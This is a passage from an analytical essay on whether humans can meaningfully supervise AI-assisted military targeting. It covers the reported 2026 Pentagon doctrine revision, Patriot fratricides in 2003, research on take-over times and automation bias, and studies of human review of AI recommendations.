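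### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon has reportedly begun to write supervision into its doctrine. On June 25, 2026, Bloomberg reported from internal documents that in April the Pentagon had approved a revised version of *Joint Targeting*, the US military's guide to choosing what to attack, in what order and by what means. The Pentagon has not published the revision (the only public edition dates from 2018), so outsiders know the new wording only through Bloomberg's reporting and other outlets' summaries of it.

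According to Amoussou's (2026) summary of the report in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, a human operator initiates every action under the current procedure. The revised text envisages systems in which AI could start some steps while a human supervises.

The summaries differ on what that human would do. In *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, describes AI initiating actions under human "control". Wondrasek (2026) quotes the phrase in English as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on a software company's blog. The English wording is probably closer to the original. It is also weaker, since a person can monitor a strike without being able to stop it. Wondrasek also writes that the human would hold a veto, but none of the phrases he quotes from the doctrine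 mentions one.

The phrase "initiates actions" also leaves unclear which actions the AI would start, since it could cover both surveillance and strikes. Suppose a program notices a missile launcher leaving its shed and sends a surveillance drone for a second look. Little harm is done if an officer learns of this a minute later. But if the program also assigns a missile to hit the launcher, the officer needs a chance to refuse before the missile is fired.

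According to Sputnik, the pace of future wars and rivals' success with AI might require fully autonomous systems. Wondrasek quotes the doctrine as seeking to "increase the tempo of operations" while warning against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". These aims conflict because checking takes time, and a commander under pressure will need more specific guidance than a warning.

The Joint Staff told Bloomberg that the revision resulted from several years of work and lessons from military operations. A defense official said that the AI tools the Pentagon uses do not select and strike targets autonomously. This can be accurate even if the passage about AI initiating actions is too, because the official was describing current tools and the passage concerns later ones.

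### Target options within seconds

Software already initiates some of the steps before a strike. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the tool does not autonomously select or strike targets, and commanders remain in charge of every decision.

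On that description, a human is still in the loop for the strike. But the agents can search without being asked each time, and the commander may not be involved until they present a finished set of options. The commander can reject any of these but cannot easily choose one that the agents left out. The people who decide what the agents look for and how the agents rank what they find will influence every later choice, and the announcement does not identify these people.

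Supervising agents may prove harder than supervising a gun. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defense intelligence security official from outside the program described how many offices now let staff build their own agents. The official considered tracking each agent's performance a major challenge and thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible. Illia Pashkov, founder of SINT Labs, told the same outlet that the danger was a confident agent without "a leash, a logbook, or a human who owns the call".

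### A command for autonomous warfare

Supervision also takes skill, and the planned Autonomous Warfare Command could help people develop it by making work with drones and robots a career. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced new job categories in each military department and career paths for "autonomous warfighters". *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each service would also set up a component command. A sailor who has worked with the same family of drones for ten years should recognize odd behavior sooner than one who arrived last month.

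In the November memo that Vincent obtained, the command's planners describe its mission as building cheap unmanned systems in quantity, adapting them quickly and "winning the cost exchange". The wording leaves open how many drones one person may supervise and who sets their limits. Hegseth also wants operators and companies to change equipment together in fast cycles. That should produce better drones, but the new career fields will need retraining rules that keep up with the updates.

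### A supervisor in name only

Critics reply that such a person will supervise very little. They raised the problem of speed at a Washington hearing in September (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that on-the-loop oversight "collapses under realistic operational conditions" because automation bias, short decision windows and the gap between machine and human speed turn supervision into rubber-stamping.

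Under supervision, attacks go ahead unexamined when the supervisor falls behind. Suppose one supervisor watches forty armed coastal drones, and each picks a boat to attack every ten minutes on average. The supervisor faces a new decision every 15 seconds. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, half of the attacks go ahead unexamined. If each attack needed approval instead, the same backlog would delay the attacks, and some boats would escape.

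The supervisor's screen may not help either. *Losing the Loop*, published by INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, describes AI systems that reinforce their own assumptions and create an "illusion of precision and control". A drone might mistake a trawler for a patrol boat, sink it and log a successful strike. If the software then uses that log to predict where patrol boats gather, it will send more drones to the fishing grounds, and the supervisor will see a rising count of successful strikes.

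ARI adds that an enemy can exploit reliance on autonomy by feeding the system misleading data. The Department of Defense requires anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in its weapons, but these do little against an enemy who paints a decoy or sends cheap boats to flood the supervisor with alerts.

"Collapses" is still too strong as a general claim. A crew watching one gun over a small patch of sea can meaningfully supervise it, mostly by choosing when to switch it on. The objection is stronger when there are more machines and when the supervisor is farther from the targets.

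### Moving judgment into planning and limits

Defenders of supervision argue, as they did for the ship's captain, that people exercise their judgment before the shot, when they set the limits. The supervisor then checks whether the planners' assumptions still hold. At the air base, that means watching for a medical helicopter or a failing radar instead of looking at sixty pictures of drones. One person can supervise many interceptors at once because the same helicopter affects all of them.

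This is a good answer, and it describes how a competent crew uses a Phalanx. Whether it works for other systems depends on facts their users would have to establish.

Planners must be able to foresee what the machine will encounter. Gary Corn, who teaches law at American University, told ABC 17 News that users need confidence that a system will operate within the law on targeting. A navy can have that confidence in a gun firing over empty water if it keeps friendly ships and aircraft out of the way, but it could hardly have it in the coastal drones operating among the ferries.

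The software must also identify cases where its classification is doubtful. The base's software gave a 93 percent probability that the ambulance service's new drone was hostile, which was too high to trigger an alert to a supervisor. Intervention by exception cannot catch errors made with high confidence. Calibration tests must therefore include kinds of objects that were missing from the training data.

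Supervisors need enough time, and few enough machines, to catch errors. A service could test how many drones one supervisor can handle by planting known errors in an exercise, such as a ferry labeled as a patrol boat, and counting how many the supervisor stops before a drone fires. If supervisors stop nine in ten errors while watching five drones but only four in ten while watching twenty, the service has a basis for setting the limit closer to five. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends data and evaluation support teams at the regional commands that use AI decision support. Those teams could run these trials.

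A drone that loses its link must also have a safe default. A drone over a ferry route can fly home, but only if its commander accepts that jamming will sometimes defeat the mission.

Finally, people have to do the planning. INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* suggests giving AI more latitude in gathering and classifying intelligence, and requiring immediate human evaluation before it designates or engages a target. Taken literally, that requirement would forbid the Phalanx's automatic mode. The proposal would also give software the most freedom in the early steps, where the defenders of supervision say human judgment now belongs.

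Military planning is already becoming more automated. Amoussou describes Thunderforge, a Pentagon project launched in March 2025 that combines intelligence and battlefield sensor data to speed up planning and help commanders decide. If a program drafts the plan and proposes the limits, and an officer has five minutes to approve both, the officer is still rubber-stamping the program's proposals, just at an earlier stage.

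The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine that this would be a "big change". It would also apply the rules to the stage where supporters of supervision say the important decisions are made. An extended directive could require a named officer to set the limits and record the reasons for them, and could set a minimum review time for plans drafted by software.

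## Can people take over when the machine hands back control?

A supervisor of armed coastal drones may do nothing for seven hours and then have less than a minute to stop an attack on a ferry. Once planners have set the drones' limits, acting in that minute is most of what the supervisor contributes, so the case for supervision depends more than any other position on whether people can take over quickly. The other positions also depend on this. A life-cycle policy can describe every hand-off and still fail if the person who receives one freezes, as Horvitz and colleagues warned. The Pentagon's directive requires a weapon that cannot finish within its limits to stop or get operator input, but seeking input helps only if the operator is ready to give it. Even under Asaro's rule, the person who approves a shot may have only seconds to judge a situation that only the software has been tracking.

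### Why watching is poor preparation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about industrial plants and flight decks. Designers automate the routine work and leave people to handle the failures, which are the hardest part of the job. Without practice at the routine work, operators lose skill and their feel for how the system normally behaves. They also have to watch for failures that rarely happen, and Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot attend well to an uneventful display for more than about half an hour.

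In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this account. They gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, varied how much of the decision-making the system did, and then made it fail. People with low situation awareness, a poor grasp of what was around them and what it meant, took longer to decide after the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the low awareness was the shift from working out an answer to being given one.

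Wilson and colleagues point out that the "loop" in that paper is mainly one of information rather than control. An operator can hold the firing button and still be outside the information loop.

The skills supervisors need most are also the ones that fade fastest. People usually keep motor skills for years, but cognitive skills fade much faster and need constant refreshing, according to *I think, therefore I hit*, a 2026 study of performance in complex aviation tasks. A drone supervisor's job relies almost entirely on cognitive skills.

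### Better routine work, worse recoveries

Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis that researchers still use as the main summary of the evidence. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if the software did more within one of Parasuraman's four stages of a task or took over a later stage. The team correlated the degree of automation with each outcome, on a scale from −1 to +1, and averaged the results.

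| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people must take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people report it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved routine work and made recoveries worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

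The trade-off was much sharper in six experiments where the software went from analyzing a situation to choosing what to do about it. In those experiments, the correlation rose to +0.68 for routine work and fell to −0.90 for recovery. The recovery figure is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured recovery after a failure, and most of the 18 experiments mainly used students as participants. It is reasonable for designers to be careful about letting software choose actions, but two experiments cannot establish a general rule.

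*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) supports the general pattern with a larger sample than earlier work. In the study, 204 students completed three half-hour sessions of simulated air traffic control. For half the students, the software found pairs of aircraft on course to come too close and automatically moved one to a new altitude. For the others, it only highlighted pairs at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to judge each pair and act. In both groups, the software handled 24 conflicts correctly and missed six. Students with the highlighting software resolved the missed conflicts faster.

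Students also caught fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue rose above their own average. Higher trust was associated with more catches, which counts against the simple idea that trust makes people careless. But an earlier study by the same group found that rising trust slowed people down. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that the findings on which mental states matter are not yet consistent.

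*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment involving a weapon. In the partly automated condition, the software located and identified the target, and the pilot kept control of the release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in that condition than under full automation. This result supports leaving the release with a person for performance reasons, apart from any legal or moral ones.

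Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results like these can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so their behavior emerges only in operation. If they are right, a defense ministry can use the laboratory evidence to decide what to worry about, but not to predict how long its own crews will take to resume control.

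### Seconds at the wheel

Researchers have published far more measurements of take-over in automated driving than in weapons. In the usual experiment, a simulated car drives itself, a signal prompts the driver to take over, and researchers time the response. *The Effects of Landmark Salience on Drivers' Spatial Cognition and Takeover Performance*, published in 2025, used a typical warning of about seven seconds before an obstacle. Its drivers kept their hands on the wheel and received thorough instructions beforehand.

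Such warnings are too short for many people. In *Highly automated driving*, also from 2025, 63 drivers took over without hitting another vehicle and 50 crashed. Of the 63, 41 stopped or slowed sharply before changing lanes. The 63 also had better situation awareness than the drivers who crashed, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

People take longer to resume control when nothing urgent is happening, and their times vary widely. In a simulator study published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to resume control without time pressure, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A system designed for the average driver would give the slowest drivers too little time.

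Some of this carries over to defense. Operators also have to notice a signal, stop what they were doing and work out what is happening, and they probably vary as much as drivers do. But a driver can look through the windshield, while an operator has only the sensors and the screen. Drivers can also slow down, which is almost always safe. An air defense officer has no equivalent, since holding fire may let an attack destroy a barracks and firing may kill a friendly pilot.

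Driving and military takeovers differ most in what counts as success. A driver who responds quickly to an obstacle has usually responded well, but people in air defense have acted with time to spare and killed their own side. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) measures reaction time separately from the quality of the takeover, and this separation is even more necessary in military trials.

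### Experiments with drone operators

Recent experiments come closer to military work, though each isolates one part of it. *Don't blame me* (2026) showed people ten drone flights of 40 seconds each. When a critical situation arose, a sound announced the hand-off. The video ran for ten more seconds, and participants then had up to seven seconds to choose one of several actions or reject them all, which gave them at most 17 seconds in total. The timing is a useful template, but the experiment studied how responsible people feel for the result, and nobody watched long enough to grow bored, so it provides little evidence about hand-offs during a night watch.

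Interruption is a more realistic difficulty, because an operator who has to take over has often been busy with something else. In *Eyes on the Mission* (2026), operators of a simulated drone mission left the task twice and returned each time to a decision, one simple and one complex. Every operator did this both with and without a decision aid that used eye tracking. The aid is a sensible idea, because software that records what an operator has already seen can point out what has changed since.

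How well people can take over depends on their workload as well as on whether they are present. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) had volunteers classify objects in a simulated combat control system using a decision tree. Anyone who followed the tree correctly would catch 87 percent of the threats and wrongly flag 4.6 percent of the harmless objects. Under heavier load, people may skip steps or run out of time, so the researchers measured accuracy at each level of load and proposed that the software adjust how many cases it sends people accordingly. By contrast, the air base's hand-off rule in the earlier example sends every doubtful drone to the watch operator, however many are already on the screen.

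### Two aircraft and one minute

The best-documented military case is the US Army's Patriot missile system in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop. During the invasion, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery that he mistook for an enemy one.

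A British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23, local time. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) says the Patriot crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that asks an aircraft to identify itself as friendly, and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide. They fired, and both men in the Tornado died.

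The battery's crew lacked almost everything that could have helped them catch their mistake. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, that gave the aircrew no warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighboring battery's radio. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered every type in the world, and the descending Tornado also fit it.

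The crew had also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found the crew had followed existing procedures and rules. The crew had a role in controlling the system but almost no information with which to judge its decisions.

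On April 2 the same system killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile, and each report made everyone more confident that it was one. The command center then ordered two launches.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's later study of its crews, gives a different account of the order. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) writes that the officer in charge said, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no ballistic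 missile, and when the interceptor switched on its seeker, it found the F/A-18.

The two accounts may describe the same words, since investigators could have counted "ready" as an order to launch. If Hawley is right, the officer made a mode error, meaning he gave a command without realizing what the system would do with it in its current setting. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) adds that Patriot radars close together and tracking the same aircraft could create false missile tracks, so two batteries that agreed may have been repeating the same error.

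False tracks were not rare. In an account preserved in the AI Incident Database, a reporter named Riggs was in a command post with operators who were staring at their screens when a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" Crews ordinarily had no technician with them.

### What changed after 2003

The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriot's protocol was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, but over Iraq there were about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile that Patriot engaged. It recommended more operator involvement, supported by new software, displays and training. It also judged the missile defense a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did any damage.

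The Army had asked Hawley for help after Major General Michael Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley had written a paper in 1992 predicting this kind of failure. After 2003 the Army added more oversight of decisions to fire, added incidents like the two shootdowns to training, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley said in 2017 that the Army had not lengthened training much and still moved people out of the job before they became proficient. He also said crews in operational tests still made similar mistakes when something unscripted happened. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

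Ding doubts that better crews would have made much difference. Tests had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, yet nobody fixed the fault or told the operators about it, and even an expert would have had too little time and information to overrule what the screen showed. This argument is persuasive for the Tornado. Although more training could have made the crew more suspicious, the codes would still have been missing. The argument is less persuasive for the F/A-18 if a misunderstood order caused the launch, since crews can train to avoid such misunderstandings.

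Much of this happened again in December 2024, when the Navy cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both airmen ejected safely. The ship's identification system had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch didn't know it was down. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the investigation found the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training and of "forceful backup", or people willing to speak up. The Navy has since spent over $55 million addressing software faults in its Aegis combat system and started 15 training initiatives.

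### A time budget

These cases and experiments suggest a simple test. A hand-off can work only if

warning time > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act.

Warning time runs from the alert to the last moment when an action can still change the outcome. The crew in the Tornado incident noticed, decided and acted within their minute, but they did not correctly understand the situation. A useful time budget must leave enough time to reach that understanding, including time to call someone with better information.

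The table applies this test to the invented air base, using the warning times calculated earlier for a slow drone and for one twice as fast. The other figures are also illustrative.

| | Slow drone | Fast drone |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | 120 s | 50 s |
| Notice the alert and acknowledge it | 10 s | 10 s |
| Understand: study the picture, call the ambulance service | 30 s | 30 s |
| Decide | 15 s | 15 s |
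| Act: give the order and launch | 5 s | 5 s |
| Time needed | 60 s | 60 s |
| Time left | 60 s | 10 s too few |

The hand-off works for the slow drone, even if the first operator misses the alert and it takes another ten seconds to reach the defense officer. It fails for the fast drone even when the operator is attentive and competent, because the operator would either skip the phone call and perhaps shoot down a blood delivery, or finish the call too late.

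Several slow drones arriving together can leave the operator too little time, just as fast drones can. The operator can acknowledge them all at once but then needs 50 seconds for each. Two drones take 110 seconds, which is within the time available, but three take 160, which is too long. On these figures, even a supervisor who receives only the three doubtful drones out of sixty has too little time.

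The planner also has to decide which crews' response times to use. If the average crew needs 60 seconds, roughly half of the crews will be slower. Planning for the time that 19 out of 20 crews can meet is safer, with that time measured as a single interval from alert to action. Adding up the slowest time for each step would overstate the total, unless the same tired operator is slow at every step.

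### Design rules

Systems should warn operators early, about the equipment as well as the target. The base could alert its operator five seconds after detecting a fast drone instead of waiting 20 seconds for a classification. That would leave 65 seconds, which is just enough. In a 2013 driving study, Christian Gold and colleagues compared warnings of five and seven seconds and found that drivers with less time decided sooner but generally did worse. Earlier warnings also mean more alerts about harmless drones, and operators may learn to ignore them. Longer-range sensors avoid that problem, and one more kilometer of range gives 20 more seconds against the fast drone.

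Neither the Tornado's crew nor the Gettysburg's watch had a warning that identification equipment had failed, though such a warning can come hours before any target appears. After the Tornado incident, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every type of failure and an identification check with a control authority after each takeoff.

The machine should hand back control in stages, starting with information, then the choice of action, and finally the trigger. Onnasch's results and the air traffic experiment both suggest that people recover better when they have been choosing actions all along, so the base's operator should decide some routine cases even when the software could. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on an interface for commanding drone fleets, also argues for letting operators move fluidly between levels of control while keeping track of the wider mission.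 This evidence for staged transfers is indirect, because the experiments compared degrees of automation rather than gradual and sudden transfers. A more specific lesson from the F/A-18 is that "ready" and "fire" should never be the same command in any mode, and that the screen should show what the next order will do before anyone gives it.

Policies should set a default for each kind of threat. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, so holding fire was the better default against a supposed anti-radiation missile, but it would have been a terrible one against the nine real ballistic missiles. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defense, without approval from its own controllers. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles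 that Patriot needed to stop.

Practice helps if it includes surprises. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 driving studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues found that people took over faster when they had already done so in the same experiment. Patriot training before the war consisted largely of what the Army's own board called "rote drills", and Hawley wants "tough cases" that make crews question the system. He also warns that the extreme situations that need a human are hard to reproduce in a simulator. Crews also have to practice with the people they will fight beside. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with its carrier group.

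### A trial for one system

A trial can show whether a particular crew can take over a particular system, which general evidence cannot. At the air base, evaluators would feed simulated drones into the live display during normal shifts, about once a week for each crew and without notice, so that most of the watch stayed as uneventful as usual. Some drones would be harmless and others hostile. Some would appear at four in the morning, while the operator was on the phone, or after a sensor had failed.

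Evaluators would record the time from alert to action and whether the action was right. Holding fire would count as right when the drone was harmless. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) is a good model for the scoring. It built failures into a simulated robot's mission, recorded when operators stepped in, and ran the simulation forward to see whether the intervention had helped. It also compared operators with different levels of expertise. The base should make the same comparison before it lets new arrivals stand a night watch.

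The base should set its pass mark before the trial begins. To be 95 percent confident that crews succeed at least 95 percent of the time, it needs 59 successes in a row, or 92 successes in 93 attempts. Twelve crews, each facing one surprise a week, would reach 60 attempts in five weeks. Fifty-nine successes by one excellent crew would be much weaker evidence about crews in general.

The trial should also include runs with the same drones and nobody at the console, so that only the default operates. If the results are just as good as with a crew, the hand-off doesn't improve the defense and only adds a person who can be blamed. If crews do better than the default against slow drones and worse against fast ones, the base should rely on crews only for the slow ones, and buy a longer-range radar or accept an automatic response for the fast ones. Each new version of the software would need at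 least a shorter repeat of the trial.

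## Does human approval catch machine errors?

The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado decided within the minute or so it had, but approved the wrong target. A person in the loop needs enough time and also has to notice when the machine is wrong. Anyone who relies on approval as a safeguard assumes that reviewers usually notice its errors. Witnesses at the September hearing told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, Oliverio reported.

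### Following bad advice and refusing good advice

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which an operator acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which an operator misses something because the machine raised no alert. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured errors of omission in a 1999 flight simulation. Students who had only the gauges noticed 97 percent of the events that mattered, while those who also had a computer aid noticed 59 percent of the events that the aid did not flag.

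The opposite mistake is algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's correct advice. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgment.

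*From Text to Trust* (2025) defines overreliance as the share of the machine's wrong answers that a person adopts, and underreliance as the share of its right answers that the person rejects. A review has to keep both low. An officer who refuses every target has no overreliance, but also rejects every target the machine identified correctly.

Reviewers can find it harder to catch errors in software that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Rare targets are also easier to miss. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching simulated baggage images missed 7 percent of targets when half the bags contained one, but 30 percent when only one bag in a hundred did. An officer checking software that is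 wrong once in 100 times has a similar task.

Workload also makes reviewers less likely to catch errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests wear down a reviewer's scrutiny until approving becomes a reflex. The reviewer may then disengage and eventually lose the knowledge needed to judge the output. This can go on for a long time before a serious error gets through.

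### Seven seconds to identify an aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, published in a journal in 2024) reports the largest experiment on AI advice in a military task. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on Directive 3000.09, and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia.

Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with 10 or 7 seconds for each picture. In most rounds, they then received advice from a "team member" and could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing, and whether it was right.

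People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. With other factors held constant, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those who knew a little, and 16 percent for those who knew most. People who had failed every practice round switched after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for people with perfect practice scores. Switching was about 3 percentage points more common in harder rounds, but those rounds combined less time with more heavily hidden aircraft, so the effect of time pressure alone cannot be isolated.

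These rates count every switch, including any that improved the answer. A follow-up study of future officers measures overreliance better. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Across all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 percent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 percent. Counting only the rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the estimates are 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the comparison group.

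Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that aversion is the more common problem. That figure is probably much too high. They counted 516 rounds for the cadets, roughly all of the cadets' easier rounds with AI advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which correct advice matched the answer the cadet had already given, so the cadet had nothing to change.

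The cadets' advantage looks real, but its cause is uncertain. They knew more about AI than the public did, and they were also better at the task. In practice, they got 77 percent correct, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. Their advantage remained after an adjustment for practice scores. But the cadets were volunteers who received a small course credit, and they were not yet officers. They were also not under fire and had no quota of targets to get through.

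In both experiments, people also answered before they saw the advice, whereas a targeting officer usually sees the machine's proposal first. That difference probably matters, because in a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that those who recorded their own reading first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first protects people against bad advice but also leads them to reject some good advice. The cadets' low rate of overreliance may therefore be a best case.

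### When adding a person lowers accuracy

Supporters of human approval tend to assume that a person and a machine together will do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this assumption with 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, the usual arrangement for a human in the loop.

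People with AI did better than people alone, with a Hedges' g of 0.64 (g measures differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium). But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54. One set of experiments in the sample used the same design for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. The results for reviews and birds show the contrast:

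| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. Someone who cannot spot a fake review, for example, cannot tell which of the AI's verdicts to overrule.

These experiments used systems that are now outdated, mostly simple classifiers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. In October 2026 their data covered 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure uses only the 171 results for which researchers had also tested the AI alone. The combinations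 did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but other features of those experiments could explain this correlation.

Improving the software will therefore not fix the problems with human approval, and may make them worse, because reviewers are more likely to lower accuracy once the machine is better than they are. But supporters of a human decision make a good point that average accuracy treats every mistake alike, while a military reviewer is there mainly to prevent one kind of mistake.

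Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer rejects 30 of the 50 but also rejects 95 of the 950 correct ones. Accuracy falls from 95 percent to 88.5 percent, so in a meta-analysis this reviewer would count as a failure, despite having prevented 30 wrongful strikes. A commander needs both numbers to judge whether preventing those strikes was worth losing or delaying 95 correct targets, and the answer also depends on what those targets could have done in the meantime.

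### Advice in fluent prose

Military staffs increasingly receive advice from language models, which can argue for an answer as well as give one. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), 162 people answered questions and could revise their answers after reading a model's analysis, giving 939 before-and-after comparisons. The analyses often helped, but all but one of the models also led some people to abandon a correct answer, for example by drawing attention to one striking cue or to a bad outcome they might regret overlooking. An intelligence analyst could likewise abandon a correct judgment after reading a paragraph about what a suspected missile crew might do if left alone.

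*From Text to Trust*, which tested models from before 2025, found that adding written analyses to an AI's recommendations did not significantly change accuracy or reliance on the AI, whether people read the analyses point by point or all at once.

Checking an agent that has carried out many steps is harder still. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people reviewing an agent's work. With the existing display, a long log with summaries, reviewers missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Reviewers using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. A headquarters that judged such a display by whether its officers liked it would draw the wrong conclusion.

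*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and should supervise the work while it is under way. This would suit the Pentagon's Agent Network, whose agents search on their own and then present finished options. But there is little evidence for any oversight design. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is either theoretical or based on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Of these experiments, only the one with the cadets' aircraft resembles a decision to use force.

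### Green's objection

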